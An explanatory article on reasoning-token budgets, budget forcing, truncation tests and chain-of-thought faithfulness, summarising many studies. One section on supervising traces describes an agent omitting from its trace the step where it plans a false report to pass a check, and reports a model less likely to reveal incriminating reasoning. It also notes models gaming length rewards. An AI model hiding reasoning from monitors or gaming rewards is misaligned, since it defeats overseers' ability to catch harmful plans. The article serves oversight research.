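# Token budgets, budget forcing and truncated reasoning in language models

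## What are reasoning tokens, budgets and truncation tests?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. The working may take up a few lines or many pages. Every word takes computing time, so developers and users often set a limit on its length, called a token budget. Researchers also stop models part-way through their working and make them answer at once, to see how much of the working the answer needed. This is called a truncation test, or early answering.

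### Tokens, traces and the marker that ends them

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce a reply, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs.

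The text that a reasoning model writes before its answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Older language models could also reason step by step if a user asked them to, but reasoning models are trained differently, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Developers reward the model when its final answer is right and mostly do not grade the trace. This training strengthens whatever habits of reasoning raise the share of right answers, whether or not they make the trace easy to read.

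The end-of-thinking marker is a special token that closes the trace and opens the answer. The model generates it like any other token, so it may never appear. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, that never produced the marker on a fair number of prompts and kept reasoning indefinitely. Without a cap, their benchmark scores were near zero, so the evaluators capped every trace at 32,000 tokens.

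OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, reports that commercial models usually use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer. Customers pay for these tokens but cannot see them. They can cap the total output, but the cap only stops the run. If the model reaches it while still reasoning, the customer pays for the trace and receives no answer. OpenAI advises new users to set aside at least 25,000 tokens.

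Customers can get only a summary of the trace, which is a poor substitute. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may omit hesitations and changes of course, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Experimenters also can't truncate a trace they can't access, so truncation tests need a model with public weights, an interface that lets the experimenter resume the model's text, or a developer's access to its own systems.

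### How much a model can do between two tokens

Each run goes once through a fixed stack of layers, and this puts a ceiling on how many consecutive steps of calculation the model can complete before it has to write something. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out the ceiling for Google's Gemma 3 models. They counted the longest chain of elementary operations, each waiting on the result of the one before, that fits between one token and the next. For the 27-billion-parameter model the chain has at most

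11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds 20 operations to a chain of more than eleven thousand. A longer text gives the model more arithmetic to do side by side, and hardly any more to do in sequence. A calculation with more consecutive steps than this must pass through the written text, because a written token is the only thing that carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Korbak and colleagues liken the trace to working memory for this reason.

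The upper limit is high, though, and it describes only what the architecture permits. Only experiments can show what a model has learned to do in one run.

Some newer designs let a model do more serial computation without writing it down. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that this depth closely follows the number of layers across open models and has grown slowly over recent years. The two exceptions they describe are looped transformers, which send the text through the same layers several times before writing a token, and latent-reasoning models, which feed their internal states back in without turning them into words. In September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used looping. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka points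 out that looping does not by itself suppress the written trace. It adds hidden computation before each token, as a bigger ordinary model also does.

### The pens problem

A teacher has three boxes of 24 pens, gives 15 pens away and shares the rest equally among three people. How many does each person get? A model's trace might contain the steps 3 × 24 = 72, 72 − 15 = 57 and 57 ÷ 3 = 19.

To run a truncation test, the experimenter copies the trace, deletes everything after "72", and adds the end-of-thinking marker and a short request for the final answer. The model then continues from there. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this after each segment of the trace in turn. The request should be for the number alone, because a model with room for a paragraph can do the subtraction in its answer, which only moves the working from the trace to the answer.

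Suppose the model answers 19 without writing out the subtraction or the division. Unless it guessed or remembered the answer, it did both steps internally, and the 57 is an unwritten step, meaning an intermediate result that the model computed but never wrote.

Suppose instead that the model answers 24. Then this model needed to write out at least one of the two steps. If it succeeds with a second cut, after "57", it can do the division without writing it out, but it can't do both the subtraction and the division that way. A cut before "72" shows whether it needed to write anything at all.

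Current models can mostly solve problems this easy from a truncated trace. Zhai and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For every model, the first segment of the trace was enough in at least half of the traces that had ended in a right answer. One of the four, QwQ-32B, wrote 23 segments on average and needed 1.2. The shortest truncated traces they tested kept one segment, so the results do not show whether the models needed even that one. They also distinguish a step that the model no longer needs from a step that was useless when the model wrote it. The test shows only that the model can reach the answer without the 57, and the model may well use the 57 when it is in the trace.

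### Right answers and same answers

When a model answers from a truncated trace, an experimenter can measure accuracy or the match rate. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The match rate is the share that agree with the answer the model gave after its full trace, whether or not that answer was correct.

In the pens problem, accuracy and the match rate can give different results. Suppose the model makes an arithmetic error in its full trace, writing 72 − 15 = 54, and answers 18. If the trace is cut after "72" and the model then gives the correct answer, 19, accuracy goes up, but the two answers don't match. If it had also answered 18 after the cut, the answers would match, but both would be wrong.

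Cutting a model's reasoning can change many of its answers without changing its accuracy. A model might solve 80 of 100 problems with full traces and 80 with cut ones. If its failures fall on different problems in the two conditions, only 60 of its answers match, so the cut changed 40% of them while accuracy stayed the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* when they cut traces on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest share of changed answers, though written reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one point.

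A customer paying for tokens wants accuracy, but a researcher testing whether the answer depended on the reasoning trace needs the match rate, because a wrong answer can depend on the trace as much as a right one. Zhai and colleagues keep only the traces that ended in correct answers, so the two scores are the same in their study, but it leaves out wrong answers.

A model can also score poorly because it doesn't finish. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports tests of compressed versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. One version scored 27.8% when it had 32,000 tokens in which to finish on its own, and 41.4% when the experimenters forced an answer at 16,000. Much of its apparent inability to solve the problems came from not stopping in time to answer.

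### Cutting the text and changing the text

A hard cap stops the reasoning trace at a fixed length, and the user gets whatever answer the model then gives. A truncation test cuts copies of the trace only for measurement and leaves the original run unchanged. The mechanics can still be identical. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses the fact that, with the same sampling procedure and random seed, a model capped at 512 tokens writes exactly the first 512 tokens of its uncapped trace. Cutting one finished trace at several points therefore gives the answer that each cap would have produced.

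This works because the model has no information about the cap. In contrast, an announced budget, such as a prompt instruction to use at most 500 tokens, can change the trace from the first word. So can an effort setting, a control with levels such as low, medium and high that developers build in through training. On the pens problem, a model with a small announced budget might write "72" and go straight to "19", a shortcut that would not appear in any truncated version of its longer trace. In budget forcing, the experimenter either inserts the end-of-thinking marker, which only cuts the trace, or blocks the marker and adds a word such as "Wait", which leads the model to produce new reasoning.

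### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard wording in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. If a note in the prompt gave the answer as 19 and the model copied it, a trace that worked through 72 and 57 would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and a critic can always find a case where it fails.

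Completeness is the extent to which the written reasoning includes the steps that the process needed. A trace can be accurate but incomplete. For example, suppose a model multiplies to get 72, subtracts to get 57 and divides to get 19, but writes only "72" and "19". Both numbers were part of the process, but the trace omits the 57.

Other definitions of a complete trace are in use, and they can classify the same trace differently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines a trace as complete when I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt P gives almost no further information about the answer A to someone who already has the trace C. This is a good way to detect a hint that influenced the answer but went unmentioned in the trace. However, a trace consisting only of "the answer is 19" would pass, even though it omits every intermediate step.

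*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a "coverage" score that is closer to completeness in the sense used here. A language model grades each trace from 0 to 4 on whether a person with the user's expertise could follow it to the same answer without adding any non-trivial step. Five reasoning models scored between 95% and 99% of the maximum on hard benchmarks, counting only correct answers. The score measures what a reader needs, so leaving out the missing 57 might not lower it, because a reader can supply that number without effort. A person can also follow a trace that doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

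### Why missing and idle steps matter to a supervisor

Developers read the traces of their AI agents, usually with a second model, to catch harmful plans before the agent acts on them. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and models tend to write it out on easier tasks anyway. The second reason is much weaker because training can change that tendency. For example, they mention that a penalty on the length of the trace might lead a model to skip important steps.

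A supervisor has little reason to worry if a reasoning trace leaves out an intermediate number, but it matters if the missing step is the one in which an agent works out that a false report would get it past a check, because the rest of the trace may then look harmless. OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that this model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace.

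Idle steps, which the model writes but the answer does not depend on, mislead in the other direction. Ten lines of checking make an answer look well founded, even if the model would have given the same answer without them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) raises the concern that automatic graders that score a trace step by step may reward fluent text written after the answer was settled.

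A load-bearing step is one that the answer depends on, and it can be incorrect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) illustrates this with grade-school mathematics, where a model can need its trace to reach the right answer even though the derivation in the trace is wrong. Readers can also misjudge a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues asked a jury of language models to judge another model's security analysis of some computer code, and gave the jury both the code and the reference answer. The jury was right 42% of the time, while approving every analysis would have been right 53% of the time.

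Someone who supervises a model by reading its trace therefore needs to find out which written steps the answer depends on and which steps the model carries out without writing them down.

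## How is reasoning length limited, and does the model comply?

There are four ways to limit a reasoning trace. Software can stop the trace from outside, a user can state a budget in the prompt, a developer can train the model to keep to a stated budget, and a customer can choose a setting the provider offers. Only stopping the trace from outside guarantees its length, but some models then continue reasoning in their answer.

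### Hard caps

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced budget forcing in *s1* (January 2025). They trained an ordinary open language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and produced a reasoning model, s1-32B. They then controlled the length of its traces from outside the model.

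1. Let the model write its trace token by token, and count the tokens.
2. If the count reaches the maximum, insert the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and let the model write its answer.
3. If the model is about to produce the marker too early, block the marker, optionally add the word "Wait", and return to step 1.
4. If the model produces the marker at any other point, leave it alone.

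Step 3 makes traces longer, and whether the extra reasoning improves answers is a separate question. Step 2 is a hard cap.

To compare this procedure with limits stated in the prompt, Muennighoff and colleagues defined a score called Control:

Control = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max]

A is the set of test runs, a is the average number of reasoning tokens in one run, and the bracket counts as 1 if a is within the limits and 0 otherwise. Control is therefore the share of runs that stayed within their limits. The researchers usually set only a maximum. Each run covered the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students.

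With budget forcing, 100% of runs stayed within the token limit because the software ends the trace. For comparison, the researchers trained a version of the model on prompts with instructions such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens", matched to traces of the right length. 40% of this version's runs stayed within the limit, and the instruction had little effect on average trace length.

| Limit stated in the prompt | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
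|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written, limit not enforced | 7,939 | 7,158 | 8,263 | 7,108 | 7,500 |
| Tokens written, hard cap at the limit | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,031 | 5,664 | 6,330 |

The model wrote between 7,000 and 8,300 tokens regardless of the limit in the prompt. Only the runs with limits of 8,192 and 16,384 tokens counted as compliant, and those limits were higher than the length it wrote anyway. The 40% compliance rate therefore overstates how far the model followed the instruction. The model also relied on the tokens beyond the limit. When the prompt set a limit of 1,024 tokens but nothing enforced it, the model solved eight of the 30 problems. With a hard cap at 1,024, it solved one.

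Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that current models cannot count tokens, so they tried a coarser unit. They split the training traces into steps at the blank lines and taught the model to count down its remaining steps. Control rose to 60%, or three of five runs, if each step counts as 100 tokens. Again, the compliant runs were those with the loosest limits. The model used an average of 123 steps when the prompt allowed 16, and 136 when it allowed 256. Sometimes it counted past zero and wrote "-1 steps left".

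The researchers then forced the trace to end when the countdown reached zero. The model now kept to the number of steps, but wrote longer steps when the limit was lower. It wrote 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 steps, and 56 with a limit of 256. Limiting steps therefore only weakly limits reasoning, because the model can fit more into each step.

A request in ordinary words was no more reliable. On the contest problems, the model wrote 6,109 tokens with no request about length, 8,033 when asked to answer after a short amount of thinking, and 9,651 when asked to think for a long time, so even the request to be brief made the traces longer. On MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems, the same request shortened them from 3,298 tokens to 2,537.

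Researchers can also limit trace length without interrupting the model, by sampling repeatedly until a trace is short enough. This always meets the limit but takes a lot of compute. Muennighoff and colleagues needed an average of 655 attempts per problem to get traces under 3,500 tokens for the contest problems.

A cap on the whole output, such as OpenAI's, may leave no tokens for the answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, avoid this by dividing a total budget of c tokens into t for the reasoning trace and s for the answer. If the trace reaches t tokens, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model begins its answer. In their tests, this gave better accuracy than cutting the whole output at c tokens or using the s1 procedure.

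### Budgets stated in the prompt

A stated budget can greatly shorten the working of models other than s1. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) added "and use less than 50 tokens", or some other number, to the usual request to think step by step. They call the method TALE. Most of their tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model and writes its working in the reply, so their token counts cover the whole reply.

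One of their examples asks how many hours a week of after-work activities will take. There is a one-hour yoga class, a cooking class nine times as long, half an hour of cheese tasting, a museum tour half as long as the cooking class, and two hours of errands. The total is 17 hours. Without any working, GPT-4o-mini answered 12.5. With step-by-step reasoning it reached 17 each time, at three different lengths:

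- 258 tokens with no budget
- 86 tokens with a budget of 50
- 157 tokens with a budget of 10

The model exceeded both budgets, and the stricter one produced the longer reply. Han and colleagues call this effect token elasticity. They found the same pattern on college-level mathematics problems with both GPT-4o-mini and Yi-lightning. As the stated budget fell, the replies first became shorter and then grew again. Their intuition, which fits the counts, is that a model that cannot meet a very tight limit ignores it and goes back to reasoning at length.

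Because of token elasticity, the smallest budget is not always the cheapest, and Han and colleagues designed a search for the best one.

1. Ask the question without a budget, and count the tokens in the reply.
2. Ask again with a budget of half that number.
3. Accept the new budget if the answer is still right and the reply is shorter than the previous one.
4. Keep halving until a budget fails either condition, and use the last one that passed.

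Without the condition on length, the search in the example above could end on a budget of 10 tokens, since the answer was still right, and the user would pay for 157 tokens instead of 86. The search also assumes that if a budget is too small for a right answer, every smaller budget is too. Han and colleagues found that this held for 91% of a sample of grade-school problems from GSM8K.

The search requires the right answer, so it cannot set the budget for a new question. For new questions, Han and colleagues ask the model to estimate how many tokens it will need, then put that estimate into the prompt. On six sets of mathematics questions, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's average reply from 461 tokens to 149, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. The method also worked on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, whose output on college-level problems fell from 1,164 tokens to 678 with almost no change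 in accuracy.

A stated budget can therefore act as a request to be brief rather than a limit. An experimenter who compares replies under budgets of 10, 50 and 200 tokens has to count the tokens in each reply, because a smaller budget may produce a longer reply.

### Training a model to keep to a budget

In 2025 several groups used reinforcement learning to make models follow a budget more closely. The model writes many answers, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The formulas reward different things, which affects what researchers can infer from the resulting traces about how much reasoning a problem needs.

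Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, end each training prompt with the instruction "Think for n tokens", where n is a random number between 100 and 4,000. They started from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward is

r = 1[answer correct] − α · |n_target − n_written|

with α = 0.0003. A right answer at exactly the target length earns 1, and a right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. At a distance of about 3,300 tokens, a right answer earns no more than a wrong answer of the requested length.

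The formula penalizes a trace as much for falling short of the target as for exceeding it. If the prompt sets a target of 2,000 tokens for the pens problem and the model solves it correctly in 50, it loses more than half of its reward. Aggarwal and Welleck accept this because this version, L1-Exact, is meant to hit the target even when fewer tokens would do. But it also means that training has rewarded the model for writing unnecessary steps, which matters to anyone reading the trace.

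They then trained a second version, L1-Max, which treats the number as a maximum:

r = 1[answer correct] · clip(α · (n_target − n_written) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A right answer exactly at the limit gets a reward of 0.5, a shorter one gets more, a longer one gets less, and a wrong answer gets nothing. This rewards the model for stopping once it has the answer. L1-Max was often at least as accurate as L1-Exact, with up to half as many tokens.

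The average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics but missed it by 20% to 40% on other subjects. The largest errors came when the prompt asked for long traces on general-knowledge questions that needed little reasoning. The measure is lenient because it compares the target with the average length over a whole set of questions, so writing 500 tokens too many on one question and 500 too few on the next counts as zero error.

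Aggarwal and Welleck object to the s1 procedure because it often stops a model in the middle of a step. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, their models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same base model under budget forcing. Other developers have adopted Aggarwal and Welleck's method, including the South Korean company Naver. Its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with both of the L1 rewards and with maximum budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

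Another approach is to count the tokens for the model. The software of Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, inserts eight special tokens into the output at equal intervals to signal how much of the budget is left. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model receives one every 250 tokens. Wen and colleagues first trained their models on worked solutions that already contained these signals, and then used reinforcement learning. Most of the reward depends on a right answer, and 15% depends on length according to

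max(1 − γ · ((B − n)/B)², 0)

where B is the budget and n is the length. The factor γ is 1 if the output is within the budget and 16 if it is over. An output that falls a quarter short keeps 94% of the length reward, and one that runs a quarter over loses all of it.

Wen and colleagues counted the individual responses that ended on their own within the budget, which is a stricter test than an average. On MATH-500, their 1.5-billion-parameter model met a budget of 2,000 tokens in 79.8% of cases, 4,000 in 95.4% and 10,000 in 97.2%. As with s1, looser budgets are easier to meet, so the 2,000-token result is the most informative about compliance. An early version of the model, trained only with budgets of 6,000 tokens, met the 2,000-token budget in 47% of cases. After the full training, the software still had to cut off about one response in five at that budget.

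In *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes its own budget and then a solution of about that length, so users can see how long the wait will be. Users who want a different length can fill in the budget themselves. Training penalizes the model for stating a budget longer than the original model's correct response to the same problem, and rewards it for keeping the solution close to the stated length.

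With a wide margin around the stated budget, early versions of this training taught the model to state inflated budgets and then write at the short end of the permitted range, where correct answers received the highest reward. When the margin was narrow from the start, the model matched the budget to the length it would have written anyway. Li, Dong and colleagues got better results by starting with a wide margin and steadily narrowing it during training.

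When one version of the model chose its own budget, 96% of responses came within 50% of the stated budget and 65% came within 20%. When the experimenters set the budget instead, at values from 50 to 2,000, the average length rose linearly with the budget but did not equal it, so a user would have to convert the length they want into the number to enter.

Li, Dong and colleagues also examined what the trained model left out. They compared responses to 381 GSM8K problems that both the original and trained models solved, and where the trained model's response was less than 70% as long as the original's. In 96% of these cases, the trained model's response was shorter because it omitted filler such as "Hmm, okay", and in the other 4% the model had found a more efficient method. In 20 other cases, the trained model got a problem wrong that the original had solved, because its shorter response left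 out a necessary step.

During training, Xu and colleagues' software cuts each trace after 1,000 tokens and then allows 1,000 tokens for the answer, without telling the model about the budget. The reward depends only on task performance. After 200 rounds of training, the model also did better under caps of other lengths. It had learned to put useful reasoning early in the trace and to answer from an unfinished one. Its traces became shorter even without a cap. On programming tasks, the average output of their larger model fell from 17,815 tokens to 11,145, with no loss of accuracy.

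To find out which part of the output had improved, they had the original model write the trace and the trained model write the answer, and then the other way round. Both parts had improved, but the answers had improved more, especially after short traces. This may be because the model had learned to finish its reasoning in the answer, where it still had 1,000 tokens. If so, the trace's token count understates how much the model wrote to solve the problem.

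### Budgets and effort settings in commercial products

Customers of commercial models can't train the model or insert markers into its trace, so they depend on the controls in the provider's interface. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide for developers, describes a token budget for older Claude models. The customer sets a budget of at least 1,024 tokens, which the guide calls "a target rather than a strict cap". The number of tokens the model actually uses varies with the task and may be well below the budget. The only strict limit is a separate one on total output, which covers both the trace and the answer.

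The guide also shows that the software writes the budget into the prompt. Customers can save money by having Anthropic store a long prompt and reuse it, but changing the budget changes the prompt and so makes part of the stored text unusable. The setting is therefore an announced budget, although it looks like a technical limit.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept a token budget, but Anthropic advises against using one. From version 4.7 onwards, including Claude Opus 5.5, a request that contains a token budget returns an error. Customers choose an effort setting instead, and the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. Claude reasoned on every request when it had a fixed budget, but at low effort it may skip reasoning entirely if the question is easy.

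OpenAI already used effort settings in early 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that its documentation said only that lower effort "can" reduce the number of reasoning tokens. They took this to mean that OpenAI could not guarantee a length, and guessed that the setting might only change the model's instructions.

An effort setting suits a customer who wants a good answer at a reasonable price, but it works poorly in experiments. If a model answers a question correctly at high effort and wrongly at low effort, it may have needed more steps, or it may have chosen a different method from the start. Comparing the two traces could help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic's interface, like OpenAI's, can return a summary instead of the trace, along with the number of reasoning tokens.

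### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

With an open model, an experimenter can insert the end-of-thinking marker anywhere, but the model may keep reasoning after it. The s1 model may have continued reasoning in its answers, which grew from an average of 665 tokens to 1,111 when Muennighoff and colleagues stopped its thinking after 16 steps.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested four open reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. They used two existing methods to choose when to stop each reasoning trace: DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, and DynaSoR, which stops when several trial answers in a row agree. The software then inserted an end-of-thinking marker. In some cases the model wrote a long answer and produced a second marker in the middle of it, as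 if it had only then finished reasoning.

How often a second marker appeared depended heavily on the model. With DEER, QwQ-32B produced one in 33.9% of cases, averaged over the five sets of questions, and Qwen3-14B in 1.3%. Of two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the 14-billion-parameter model produced one in 16.3% of cases and the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 2.2%. Size alone can't explain these differences, because Qwen3-14B and the larger DeepSeek model are about the same size.

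Koh and colleagues found second markers only when a trace had been forced to stop. This included traces that had reached their maximum length, so the problem affects ordinary hard caps as well. Second markers also became more common as more reasoning was removed. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, they were rare when DEER had removed less than a fifth of the trace, and appeared in about 40% of cases when it had removed more than nine-tenths.

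The text between the inserted marker and the model's own marker looks like reasoning. In the affected contest problems, this text was typically 4,674 tokens long and used the word "Wait" 22 times. After its own marker, the model typically wrote a normal answer of 463 tokens with no "Wait". The text between the markers tended to be longer when the stop had removed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.67 over 168 cases.

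Counting second markers probably misses some continued reasoning, because a model can also reason in its answer without producing one. Qwen3-14B seems to do this. With DynaSoR, it produced a second marker in only about 3% of cases, but its answers averaged 1,786 tokens, compared with 822 after a full trace. When Koh and colleagues blocked the second marker in the larger DeepSeek model, its answers grew from 1,252 tokens to 2,189, and accuracy fell.

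Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted marker fails because the model gives it too little attention, the weight a model places on each earlier token when it generates the next one. To test this, they added a constant to the marker's attention score while the model wrote its answer. In most of their tests on the DeepSeek model, the constant was 4, which multiplies the marker's weight relative to any other token by about 55. With DEER, the share of answers with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. The same change applied to the token just before the marker made second markers more common, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model's attention in general.

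The change worked less well on QwQ-32B, where second markers fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. It also produced a second marker in 60% of cases when the experimenters skipped the trace. Koh and colleagues infer that the model has learned to reason after the marker, and that extra attention to the marker does not undo this.

The change in accuracy suggests that the extra text was useful. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model had produced a second marker on 99 problems. With more attention on the inserted marker, its answers to these problems became less than half as long, and its accuracy on them fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, or 12 fewer correct answers. On the 44 affected GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 68.2%. Accuracy rose slightly on the unaffected problems in both sets, so the change did not make the model worse across the board. The most likely explanation, which Koh and colleagues also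 give, is that the model had been using its answer to make up for some of the reasoning that the early stop had removed.

The benefit is confined to those problems. Averaged over all five question sets, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1% with the change in attention, even though it wrote much less. Simpler methods gave similar results. Inserting the marker twice reduced second markers to 4.4% and left accuracy unchanged. Adding a template for the final answer directly after the marker cut the average answer to 136 tokens, with an accuracy of 74.2%. The model could therefore already answer most questions at the point where DEER stopped it, and the continued reasoning mattered for a minority.

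When a model continues reasoning in its answer, the customer saves less than expected. A truncation test needs a strict limit on the answer as well as the reasoning, as in the pens problem. Wen and colleagues set such a limit when a trace runs over its budget. Their software cuts the trace, inserts the marker and the words "Final Answer", and then allows the model 50 more tokens.

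## How much accuracy is lost when reasoning is cut short?

Qwen3-14B loses about 17 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions from many subjects when its reasoning is cut off at 512 tokens, 6 points at 2,048 and almost nothing at 8,192. The loss can be much larger on hard mathematics, and there may be none on grade-school problems. Published figures also differ because researchers treat unfinished runs differently.

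### Accuracy at each budget

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) got the figures for Qwen3-14B in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* by letting the model write full reasoning traces for 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. They cut the traces at several lengths and took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model could not continue reasoning in its answer. If a run had ended by itself before the cut, they kept the model's original answer.

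| Budget in tokens | 0 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs still unfinished | 100% | 80.6% | 31.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy of unfinished runs | 50.4% | 52.4% | 50.3% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy of all runs | 50.4% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 76.6% | 76.4% |

Without a cap, the model scored 76.8%. The bottom row shows the accuracy a customer would get under a hard cap, which rises steadily until nearly every run has finished. The row above it covers only the runs still going at each budget, so the set of questions changes from one budget to the next. Its accuracy stays near 50% up to 8,192 tokens, but because of that change, this doesn't mean reasoning achieved nothing. At 8,192 tokens, 29 of the original 500 runs are still going, mostly on questions the model finds hard, and only five remain at 16,384.

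A plot of unfinished runs alone can even show accuracy falling when no answer has got worse. Suppose that three of four runs would answer correctly if stopped now, and that two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the runs still going drops from 75% to 50%. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate this effect from real changes in the answers. Let A(T) be 1 if the answer forced at budget T is correct and 0 if not, let τ be the length at which a run ends, and let M(T) be the accuracy among runs that last at least T tokens. For a larger budget T′,

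M(T′) − M(T) = E[A(T′) − A(T) | τ ≥ T′] + ( E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T] )

The first term compares the same runs at one budget and the next, so it measures how the extra reasoning changed their answers. The term in large brackets measures the effect of other runs finishing and leaving the group.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, using the harder problems in MATH-500. Accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The runs that continued improved by 20.0 points, but easier runs finished and left the group, which lowered its accuracy by 24.4 points. They tested eleven combinations of model, problem set, numerical precision and budget. Accuracy among unfinished runs fell in ten of them, each time because of the change in which runs remained.

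A cap without a forced answer distorts the curve in another way, because every unfinished run counts as wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) describes a small check on 50 MATH-500 problems, using a model trained on another model's outputs. A cap of 600 tokens cut off 58% of the traces, so the measured accuracy mostly reflected the cap. A cap of 4,096 still cut off 22%. Trace lengths clustered at two extremes, with 22 traces under 750 tokens and 11 over 4,000. For such a model, a cap of 2,000 tokens leaves many traces untouched and stops others long before they would finish.

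Some researchers instead cut every trace to the same fraction of its full length, as *Mid-Think* (2026) does for mathematics and science questions. Every trace is then unfinished, so the results don't mix finished and unfinished runs. But hard questions get larger budgets than easy ones, and nobody could set these budgets in advance, because the full length is unknown until the model finishes.

Longer traces raise accuracy in Carlon and colleagues' table because of what the model wrote about the question, and extra tokens alone did not have this effect. When they replaced each cut trace with an equally long one from a different question, Qwen3-14B's accuracy, averaged over budgets, fell by 17.8 points. Using the same number of random tokens instead lowered it by about 13 points.

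### Stated limits and effort settings

Curves based on a budget stated in the prompt are harder to interpret, since the model may not keep to the budget. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on grade-school problems with a stated budget of 256, and 735 with a stated budget of 1,024. Accuracy was the same at every stated budget. The model used only about 1.7 times as many tokens at the larger budget, but a plot against the stated budget would suggest that tokens can be cut fourfold with no loss of accuracy.

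Carlon and colleagues found an even weaker response in Qwen3-14B. They told the model it had at most 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens and asked it to choose a suitable strategy. The median trace on MMLU-Pro stayed between 881 and 929 tokens under all four limits. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, the median was 3,741 tokens under the tightest limit and 3,925 under the loosest. Only 1.9% of the GPQA traces met the 512-token limit.

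The prompt made traces 12% to 17% shorter, but the number in it hardly mattered. To see whether the model retained the number, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the stated budget from the model's internal activations. On GPQA, the classifier identified which of the four budgets the prompt stated about 94% of the time at the end of the prompt, but it did no better than chance after 64 tokens of reasoning.

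The shorter traces were also no better when stopped early. Carlon and colleagues cut the traces written with and without the prompt at the same points and compared the answers. On GPQA, accuracy differed by −0.5 to +1.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, it differed by +2.0 points at 512 tokens and by no more than one point at larger budgets.

A plain request to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly worked better than any numeric token budget. In a test with eight runs on each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions, this instruction shortened the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679. With a hard cap at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from an increase in the share of runs that finished within the cap, from 20% to 36%. But even in pairs where neither run finished, accuracy was 2.7 points higher with the concise trace.

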